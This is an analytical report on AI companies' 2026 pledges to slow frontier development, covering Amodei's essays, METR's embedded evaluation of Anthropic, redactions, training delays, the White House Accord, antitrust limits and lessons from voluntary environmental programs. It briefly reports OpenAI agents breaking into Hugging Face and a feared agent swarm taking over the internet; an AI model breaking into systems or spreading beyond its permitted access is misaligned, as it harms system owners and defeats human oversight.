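California's lawsuit might eventually do that. The state sued on the day OpenAI announced its assessors, but the lawsuit did not prompt the program, because Transluce had published its own terms three days earlier. The state has reason to demand training schedules, computing logs and internal messages from the summer of 2026, since they could help prove its claims about OpenAI's safeguards. In the San Francisco insulin case, a judge saw the laboratory notebooks only after 18 years. A settlement could keep OpenAI's records private for as long.

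## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had endorsed it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors, which he called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally badly behaved but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

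He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. By 2026 models could do both, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each leading company takes in a team of them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.
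- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

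Only the first step was a commitment, and it bound only Anthropic. Amodei set no target for how much Anthropic would slow down, and he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The company could keep its promise about evaluators without slowing down, because evaluators only observe. Amodei included the step because outsiders would need access to the company to verify any later slowdown.

In their endorsements, the leaders of the other companies committed to even less. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when each one responded. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators access to OpenAI. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working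 through. Neither Musk nor Hassabis named any step his own company would take.

That night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape the rules in its favor.

### METR's access to Anthropic

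About a month later, Anthropic began carrying out its promise by giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive material, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

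METR had worked under worse terms before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts.

Anthropic also uses the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. It prefers to show them evidence rather than publish it, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training.

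A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges's reasons were that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave them, and that they were too close to the people they would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have had to decline the job under the rules for financial audits.

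### What METR found and what it could not publish

On November 5 METR published its first major study of Anthropic's internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much faster the company's models have been improving and how much of the acceleration is due to AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

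Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. In its main measurement, scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, but other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

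Amodei was therefore calling for a slowdown while his company was speeding up, as Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He broke no promise, because he had not promised any particular pace. But if METR repeats the study in a year with the same methods, outsiders could compare the two results to see whether Anthropic has slowed down, although the estimate's range is so wide that they could detect only a large change.

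Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic, which for this study had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing but could not show them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Publishing ways to speed up AI research would indeed undermine the slowdown that Amodei wants, but the same argument protects Anthropic's trade secrets, and the company decides when it applies.

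Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also stopped part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This division would probably have been the best evidence METR could have examined of whether the company had changed its priorities. OpenAI has never published the equivalent figure for its 2023 promise either.

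The dropped check supports Gyges's argument about authority. The argument about independence looks weaker now, because two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published findings that the company can't have welcomed. Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research. The private version called it "plausible" that the speedup exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

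The study began on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, so his promise did not cause it. The promise may well have led to the larger team and the loss of the veto in October. METR's later reports will be better evidence of what changed, because METR will have done all the work for those reports under the new terms.

### The measures of November 30

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for a US law on advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He also described the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily, which he said the company hoped to "formalize" over time.

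One proposed rule would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had removed a similar promise from its own policy in February.

#### Staff transfers

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had in recent months moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams, and their new assignments had no end date. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

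Anthropic told Fortune in early September that it had shifted about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Those transfers began before Amodei's first essay, so they cannot count as follow-through on the call he made in September. The later transfers were probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic, because they take people away from building new models. The size of that sacrifice depends on how large their former teams were and whether Anthropic hires replacements, and Nolan reports neither.

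#### The delayed training run

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a pause in pretraining.

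The dates suggest that the delay had barely begun when Amodei announced it. If it lasts six weeks and ends in January, the run was due to start on November 20 or later, though a longer delay would allow an earlier start. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had decided "recently", so outsiders do not know whether the decision came weeks before the planned start or days before the essay.

Some readers suspected that Anthropic had given up nothing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent its computing power on their later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a trick. That offers some protection, but only staff who knew the original schedule could recognize the trick.

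An internal schedule from October would mostly settle whether Anthropic delayed the run, because it would show whether the company was then planning it for November or had already planned it for January. Even a real delay might have slowed the company less than it seems, since Anthropic could have used the idle chips for reinforcement learning and improved its existing models faster.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may have lost less ground than this suggests, since its main rival may have been delayed too. Another LessWrong commenter estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that fall.

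#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described this as an experiment. The law he envisions would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait.

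Research continues during the wait because staff can keep using the previous model. They lose only two weeks of the extra help the new model would have given them. This loss is very small if the new model is only slightly better. The loss grows with the size of the improvement, but so does the value of having two weeks to test the model.

Under the rule, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended. The rule also applies only to research aimed at improving capabilities, so staff could presumably use the new model for safety research right away. Many projects improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

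#### What METR could check

METR finished its study on October 29, a month before the second essay, so it has not verified any of the November measures. Its embedded team may have enough access to verify them.

| Measure | Who vouches for it so far | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Access for METR | Anthropic, and METR through its published work | Requests that Anthropic refused, and METR's own reports |
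| Staff transfers | Amodei | Headcount by team before and after, including new hires |
| Six-week delay | Amodei | Training schedule from before the decision, and computing logs |
| 14-day wait | Amodei | Date when training ended, and first use of the model in research |

METR saw some records of this kind for its November study, namely headcount figures and the dates when new models became available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates would show whether the company kept to the 14-day wait, unless a smaller group of researchers had started using the model earlier.

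### Which releases Anthropic held back

News reports differ on what the November pause covered. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz likewise lists "pausing model launches" among the company's voluntary steps. Nolan refers to a pause in releasing the next model but describes a delay in training it.

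Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 that same month (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a pause on general releases cannot have covered all of November. The pause may have started after the launch, or Amodei may have been referring to past decisions, such as restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April.

The delay in pretraining is easier to reconcile with the launch, because Anthropic had already trained Fable 5.2 and the delay applies to a later model. The delay will probably postpone that model's release, although Anthropic could make up the time in the later stages of training or in testing.

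Neither Nolan nor Lotz names a finished model that Anthropic held back in November. The company does have models it has never released, and METR used data on them in its study. But their existence is weak evidence of restraint, since a company may also leave a model unreleased because a better one is nearly ready.

### The stock listing and the critics

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. The shares opened about 7 percent higher that day and closed up 15.9 percent.

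Anthropic may have waited until it had investors' money to mention the delay, or it may have decided on the delay only in late November, shortly before the run was due to start. The timing fits both explanations. If Anthropic made the decision before the listing, board minutes and documents prepared for investors might show it.

The rise in the share price doesn't prove the delay cost the company nothing. Investors may have believed that better security would protect the company or that six weeks mattered little. They may also have been reacting to other news. Anthropic published four papers on cryptography the same day, based on results one of its internal models had found. Even if the announcement caused the rise, that would show only that investors approved of the announcement.

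Being listed gives Anthropic one new reason to tell the truth. If a public company misleads investors about something important, shareholders can sue it and regulators can act against it, and the training date of Anthropic's next model probably counts as important. The $81 billion also makes it easier for Anthropic to afford a delay.

The cryptography results suggest another motive for the delay. Rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had circulated over the preceding weekend. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that a panel of outside experts found that the published method did not break the current US standards. Still, a company whose model can make such discoveries has good reason to protect the next model's weights from theft, regardless of what its chief executive has said about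 pacing. This motive is compatible with Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay, because a discovery is not a security incident.

Anthropic was also under pressure from people who cared about safety, including some of its former staff. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a dire warning about AI shortly before Amodei's September essay. In late November, Fortune reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke.

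This pressure gave Anthropic a reason to make an announcement, but it could also have led to real changes. The staff transfers and the wait address the critics' complaint about self-improvement. The transfers took more than 100 people away from building Anthropic's models, and a company that only wanted better publicity could have chosen a gesture that left them in place.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's larger strategy. Amodei says Anthropic sets an example that others follow, which he calls a "race to the top", and that its example has more influence when the company is in the lead. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks pulling rivals up to them does little to make up for making everyone go faster. Amodei also claims that Anthropic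 has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Mowshowitz accepts that this has sometimes been true.

### Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

Neither Google DeepMind nor SpaceXAI appears to have disclosed a comparable step by early December. Nolan's and Lotz's reports on the November essay mention no delayed training run, staff transfers or embedded evaluators at either company. Both articles are about Anthropic, so they could have left out a smaller measure elsewhere. A company can also slow down without announcing it.

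For now, the endorsements by Hassabis and Musk resemble signatures on an open letter. They may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to act, because neither had to fear that Hassabis or Musk would mock him for it. But they included no commitment specific enough for anyone to say that Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI had failed to meet it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, seventeen days after the endorsements, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Anthropic was one of the signatories. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits for their most advanced models, and that the accord left open the possibility of later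 legislation. The terms include internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards.

None of the reported terms requires a company to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's coverage. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is not legally binding. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. It might also face a claim that it deceived the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI over its safety promises.

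So far, the clearest follow-through has come from companies that had already promised it. When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it cited both the accord and the commitment Amodei had made on September 12. OpenAI's assessors, who arrived in November, also followed a promise Altman had made before the accord. The accord could be credited with a change only if it led to something new at a signatory that had made no earlier promise, such as an outside audit with a published result.

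There has been some progress on Amodei's third step, coordination between governments. In his November essay, he welcomed White House moves toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it would not limit anyone's AI development.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Amodei's second step, coordination between companies, may be illegal in some forms. US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly could look like such a limit. In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety.

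Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit within a week, on September 18. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and courts usually want more than evidence that competitors said or did similar things at about the same time. Four leaders publicly supporting the same idea within nine hours looks coordinated, but Musk and Hassabis did not say what their companies would do, so it is hard to identify what they would have agreed to. That vagueness may be a good legal defense, though it also makes their endorsements nearly useless as pledges of restraint.

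The case for acting jointly is that each company has a reason to continue if it expects the others to. Lawfare cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every AI laboratory to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Lawfare argues that an effective pause has to be collective and verifiable.

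The most useful kind of pledge, a promise to delay the next training run if rivals do the same, is also the riskiest under antitrust law. It keeps a company from falling behind its rivals, but it closely resembles an offer to limit production together. A company that promises to delay whatever its rivals do is acting alone, which is generally lawful. Common safety standards are probably safer than limits on speed, since competitors in many industries write standards together. A White House ceremony does not change this much, because informal government encouragement does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law.

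In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most of those who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators could specify which information companies may share without discussing release dates or the size of training runs, for example information about security failures or dangerous test results.

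According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Anthropic has since acted on the same view by taking steps that did not need a rival's agreement: the METR access, the staff transfers, the delay and the 14-day wait. The legal risk can explain why the four companies have announced no joint limit, but not why Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have announced none of their own.

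## Which pledge designs went with changed behavior

The nine cases contain 22 restraint pledges that can be compared. The table leaves out promises only to admit evaluators, and the White House Accord of 2026, because neither required restraint. Evidence counts as strong if it comes from grant files, contracts or court records, medium if it comes from detailed documents or several witnesses, and weak if it is mostly the pledger's own account.

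| Pledge | Precise scope | Deadline | Person or office responsible | Cost to the pledger | Outside checking | Penalty | Exit clause | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' pause, 1974 | Yes | In effect, a meeting in February 1975 | None | Medium | No | No | No | Changed, then ended as planned | Medium |
| Virologists' pause, 2012 | Yes | 60 days, extended to a year | None | Low at first | No | No | No | Probably changed, then ended openly | Weak |
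| US funding pause, 2014 | Yes | No | Funding agencies | Low; laboratories paid | Of laboratories | On laboratories | Urgent work exempt | Changed, then loosened in 2017 | Strong |
| US funding halt, 2025 | Partly | 120 days, missed | NIH leadership | Low; laboratories paid | Of laboratories | On laboratories | No | Changed, in force in November 2026 | Strong |
| Google's weapons clause, 2018 | Partly | No | Senior executives | Unclear | No | No | Google could revise it | Partly changed, reversed in 2025 | Medium |
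| DeepMind on autonomous weapons, 2018 | No | No | None | Unknown | No | No | Ends when laws exist | Disputed | Weak |
| Robot makers' letter, 2022 | Partly | No | None | Low for some | No | No | No | Absorbed by some, unclear for Unitree | Weak |
| Anthropic's military limits, 2026 | Partly | No | None | High | No | On the customer | No | Changed: it refused to drop them | Strong |
| OpenAI's military limits, 2026 | Partly | No | OpenAI staff | Low | No | On the customer | Limits follow law and policy | Mostly absorbed | Medium |
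| IBM on facial recognition, 2020 | No | No | None | Unknown | No | No | No | Disputed | Medium |
| Amazon on facial recognition, 2020 | No | One year, then open-ended | None | Probably medium | No | On customers | No | Probably changed, in a narrower form | Weak |
| Microsoft on facial recognition, 2020 | Partly | No | None | Low | No | On customers | Ends with a national law | Mostly absorbed | Medium |
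| Meta on facial recognition, 2021 | Yes | No | None | Medium | No | No | Narrower uses kept | Changed, perhaps because of lawsuits | Medium |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | None | Low | No | No | End with regulation | Unclear | Weak |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | February 2025, for plans | None | Low | No | No | Companies set their own thresholds | Plans published, restraint untested | Medium |
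| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Partly | At a threshold | An officer | High if triggered | No | No | Emergencies, later rivals | Absorbed, withdrawn in 2026 | Medium |
| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, 2023 | Partly | Before release | The same officer | Medium | No | No | The same | Changed | Medium |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 | No | Four years | Two team leaders | Depends on the reading | No | No | No | Disputed | Medium |
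| OpenAI's threshold for hacking, 2026 | Yes | At a threshold | Company leaders | Medium | No | Possibly, under California law | If rivals lack safeguards | Changed | Medium |
| OpenAI's limits on training, 2026 | Partly | For some work | Safety and security teams | Medium | No | No | OpenAI decides | Changed | Weak |
| Anthropic's November measures, 2026 | Partly | January, for the delay | None | Medium | Not yet | No | Anthropic decides | Too early to tell | Weak |
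| Google DeepMind's and SpaceXAI's endorsements, 2026 | No | No | None | None | No | No | None needed | Absorbed so far | Weak |

None of the 22 pledges counts as broken, but most were worded too loosely, or covered work too well hidden, for anyone to prove a breach.

The ratings are judgments, and it is hard to rate a promise fairly when you already know how it turned out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also account for half of the rows, so the table provides far fewer than 22 independent tests.

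### What the design features explain

A precise scope is the design feature that best matches the outcomes. All five pledges with a precise scope changed practice, at least for a time, and none of the five absorbed pledges had a precise scope. But the wording may not have caused the change. People who intend to act have less reason to write vaguely, and a change is easier to document when everyone knows what was supposed to stop. There are exceptions. Amazon never defined "police" but probably gave up some business. NIH suspended more than 40 awards even though its staff and leadership disagreed about the 2025 definition, because the leadership chose the broader reading.

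Four of the eleven pledges that changed practice had an end date, and none of the absorbed ones did. But the restraint rarely ended on that date. The virologists' 60 days became a year, the government's 120 days became about a year and a half, and Amazon's one year became indefinite. A deadline may matter more at the start, because people give something up more readily if they expect to get it back.

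Naming a responsible person seems to matter less than what that person controls. Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best test because it put one officer in charge of both the level 3 safeguards and the promise to pause, and only the safeguards changed practice. The policy required the safeguards before Anthropic could release a level 3 model, so everyone who wanted a release had a reason to help build them. OpenAI's 2026 rules worked similarly, but the leaders of its 2023 safety team could not withhold anything their colleagues wanted. The 1974 and 2012 pauses are exceptions, because scientists observed them even though nobody was in charge.

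Cost is harder to test. An absorbed pledge costs nothing by definition, so the useful measure is the cost the pledger expected if it had to keep its word. Anthropic's promise to pause could have been the most expensive in the table, and the company withdrew it before it had to pause. Downs and colleagues argue that deeper promises need heavier penalties, which fits this case. It does not fit Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits, because the company accepted a large loss even though no penalty clause forced it to.

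It is nearly impossible to tell from these cases whether outside checks or penalties affect behavior, because almost no pledger accepted either. None set a penalty in advance for breaking its own promise. In the two US funding halts, the government checked the laboratories and could cut off their funding, and practice changed both times. Practice also changed in nine cases without outside checks, although the evidence for most of those is weaker, partly because nobody checked them.

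Exit clauses do not distinguish the pledges that went with changed behavior from those that did not. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra even though its framework contained a clause about rivals. Anthropic rewrote its pledge instead of using its exit clause, and Google rewrote its pledge without needing one. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) describes the same risk in environmental programs, where a sponsor can earn a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken them. An organization that can rewrite its pledge alone has, in effect, the broadest possible exit clause, and nearly every organization in the table could rewrite its pledge this way.

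### What studies of many firms found

Environmental researchers have compared thousands of factories inside and outside voluntary programs. Their main difficulty is that firms choose whether to join. A program will look better than it is if clean firms join to get credit for what they already do, and may look worse if dirty firms join for cover.

The US chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989, when public trust was falling after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and graded their own progress. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

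King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms, using the toxic releases that the factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join the program. After it began, nonmembers cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. Relative to their sectors, members improved about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year more slowly than nonmembers.

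Because firms chose whether to join, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. In this comparison, the difference in improvement relative to the sector was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left in those years, so the test could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve the problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the factory being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local political pressure over a factory in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also put its Louisiana factory in the program without otherwise changing how that factory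 runs. The method fails if the company carries cleaner techniques from one factory to the other.

The 2013 study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equaled nearly four years of typical reductions. The earlier version used a smaller sample and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to plant size in some calculations and no clear change in others. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members cut pollution more than other plants on average.

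King and Lenox suggest that joining might worsen a firm's behavior because membership makes good and bad firms look alike and gives each some protection when something goes wrong. Members can then make less effort. A restraint pledge could have the same effect if journalists and regulators pay less attention to a company once it has signed.

The program may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* studied accidents in the same industry, and later researchers cite it as evidence that self-regulation can help. This would make sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

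Responsible Care did not require outside certification until 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. By contrast, factories certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, face a yearly outside audit, although the standard has no real sanctions. It tells a firm how to organize its environmental work but sets no pollution limits.

Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) compared more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others. Their companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, measured how often facilities broke clean air rules. Only 151 of its 3,709 facilities were certified. Potoski and Prakash adjusted the comparison for how likely each facility was to seek certification, which they estimated from past emissions, inspections and other traits. Certification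 reduced the share of months out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years they examined.

That adjustment assumes that past emissions affect compliance only by making certification more or less likely. This is debatable, because a dirtier factory may also find the rules harder to meet. The benefit may also be smaller. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) cites another analysis by Potoski and Prakash in which certified facilities spent only about one week less out of compliance.

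Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, while *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that ISO 14001 attracted cleaner ones, which then improved further. Auditing may have caused that improvement, or it may have discouraged firms with something to hide from applying. Either effect would be useful to someone designing a pledge, but only the first would mean that the pledge changed firms' behavior.

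Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of 103 studies of 23 programs in their meta-analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* They found that participants' environmental performance improved more in programs with more rigorous internal rules. The pooled result still has whatever selection bias the original studies had. Coglianese and Nash also describe a "participation paradox," in which the programs that offer members the most tend to set demanding entry requirements and so attract the fewest members. The US Environmental Protection Agency's flagship program for environmental leaders had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities.

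### Rival explanations

Even when practice changed after a pledge, something else may have caused both. Five explanations come up repeatedly in the nine cases.

**The pledger was already sincere.** An organization that cares about a danger might hold back with or without a public promise. This is the hardest explanation to rule out for any single pledge. Anthropic's leaders might have refused the Pentagon's terms even if they had never published their limits. But sincerity alone does not explain why one organization treats two promises differently. OpenAI had the same chief executive in 2023 and 2026, and Anthropic's safeguards and promise to pause came from the same document. Economists can better separate the effects of sincerity and pledging in the chemical industry, because they can compare thousands of plants and some firms joined for reasons unrelated to a given plant, but they have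 nothing similar for the AI companies.

**The organizations gave up little.** This explains several of the absorbed pledges. Microsoft had no US police departments as customers, and Boston Dynamics already banned weapons on its robots. The same explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's military limits or Amazon's decision to extend its halt rather than let it lapse. It partly fits the biologists' 1974 pause.

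**A funder or customer held the power.** In 2014 Kawaoka defended his experiments but accepted limits on new projects once NIH controlled his funding. In 1974 scientists paused without any such funding rule. So money can be enough to produce restraint, but it isn't always necessary. It can also work against restraint. The Pentagon used its buying power to remove limits from AI contracts, and most of its suppliers accepted.

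**Staff could protest or leave.** At Google, staff protest ended the Maven contract in 2018 but did not stop the classified contract of 2026. Fewer signatures, the company's greater interest in military work, or a weaker job market for protesters might explain the difference, but the public record does not show which. After most of the leaders of its safety effort left in 2024, OpenAI still did not provide the computing power it had promised.

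**A law was coming.** Studies of pollution suggest that the threat of regulation may explain some of the changes that followed pledges. In the 1990s, under the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, companies promised to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash cite one estimate that the program reduced releases by 28 percent in three years. But other researchers found that firms had made most of the cuts before the program started, and that in the chemical industry the benefit disappeared once they excluded two substances that an international treaty was already phasing out. The agency had also announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programs work best when regulation is a real threat, and that even then the effects are usually small. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*,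 found that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's own regulations are.

The 1974 pause is the clearest case of changed behavior without a legal threat, since the bills in Congress came later. For AI companies, the effect of legal pressure has been almost impossible to separate from other explanations since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI applied its threshold for hacking under that law. Anthropic removed its promise to pause a month or two after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law was one of them, but a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less.

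### From pollution to a technology race

The warning about self-assessment also applies to the AI companies that signed the White House commitments. They were in much the same position as the chemical firms, which graded themselves, faced no expulsion and shared a damaged reputation. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing what people believe instead of fixing the problem. They add that antitrust law often keeps an association from punishing its members. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to joint limits on AI.

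The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI companies. A factory that cuts its emissions spends money but keeps its place in the market, while an AI company that delays a training run may lose its lead. How much it loses depends on what rivals do in the meantime, so voluntary restraint should be harder to sustain in a race. The evidence for audits is also limited because it comes mostly from ISO 14001, a standard for organizing work that did not require any company to stop making its main product.

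Researchers could test the effect of Responsible Care because federal law required factories to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined. AI companies have no comparable duty to report how much computing power they use for each purpose or when their training runs start and stop. Without such records, a company can more easily neglect its pledge, and outsiders will have trouble doing similar studies of AI pledges.

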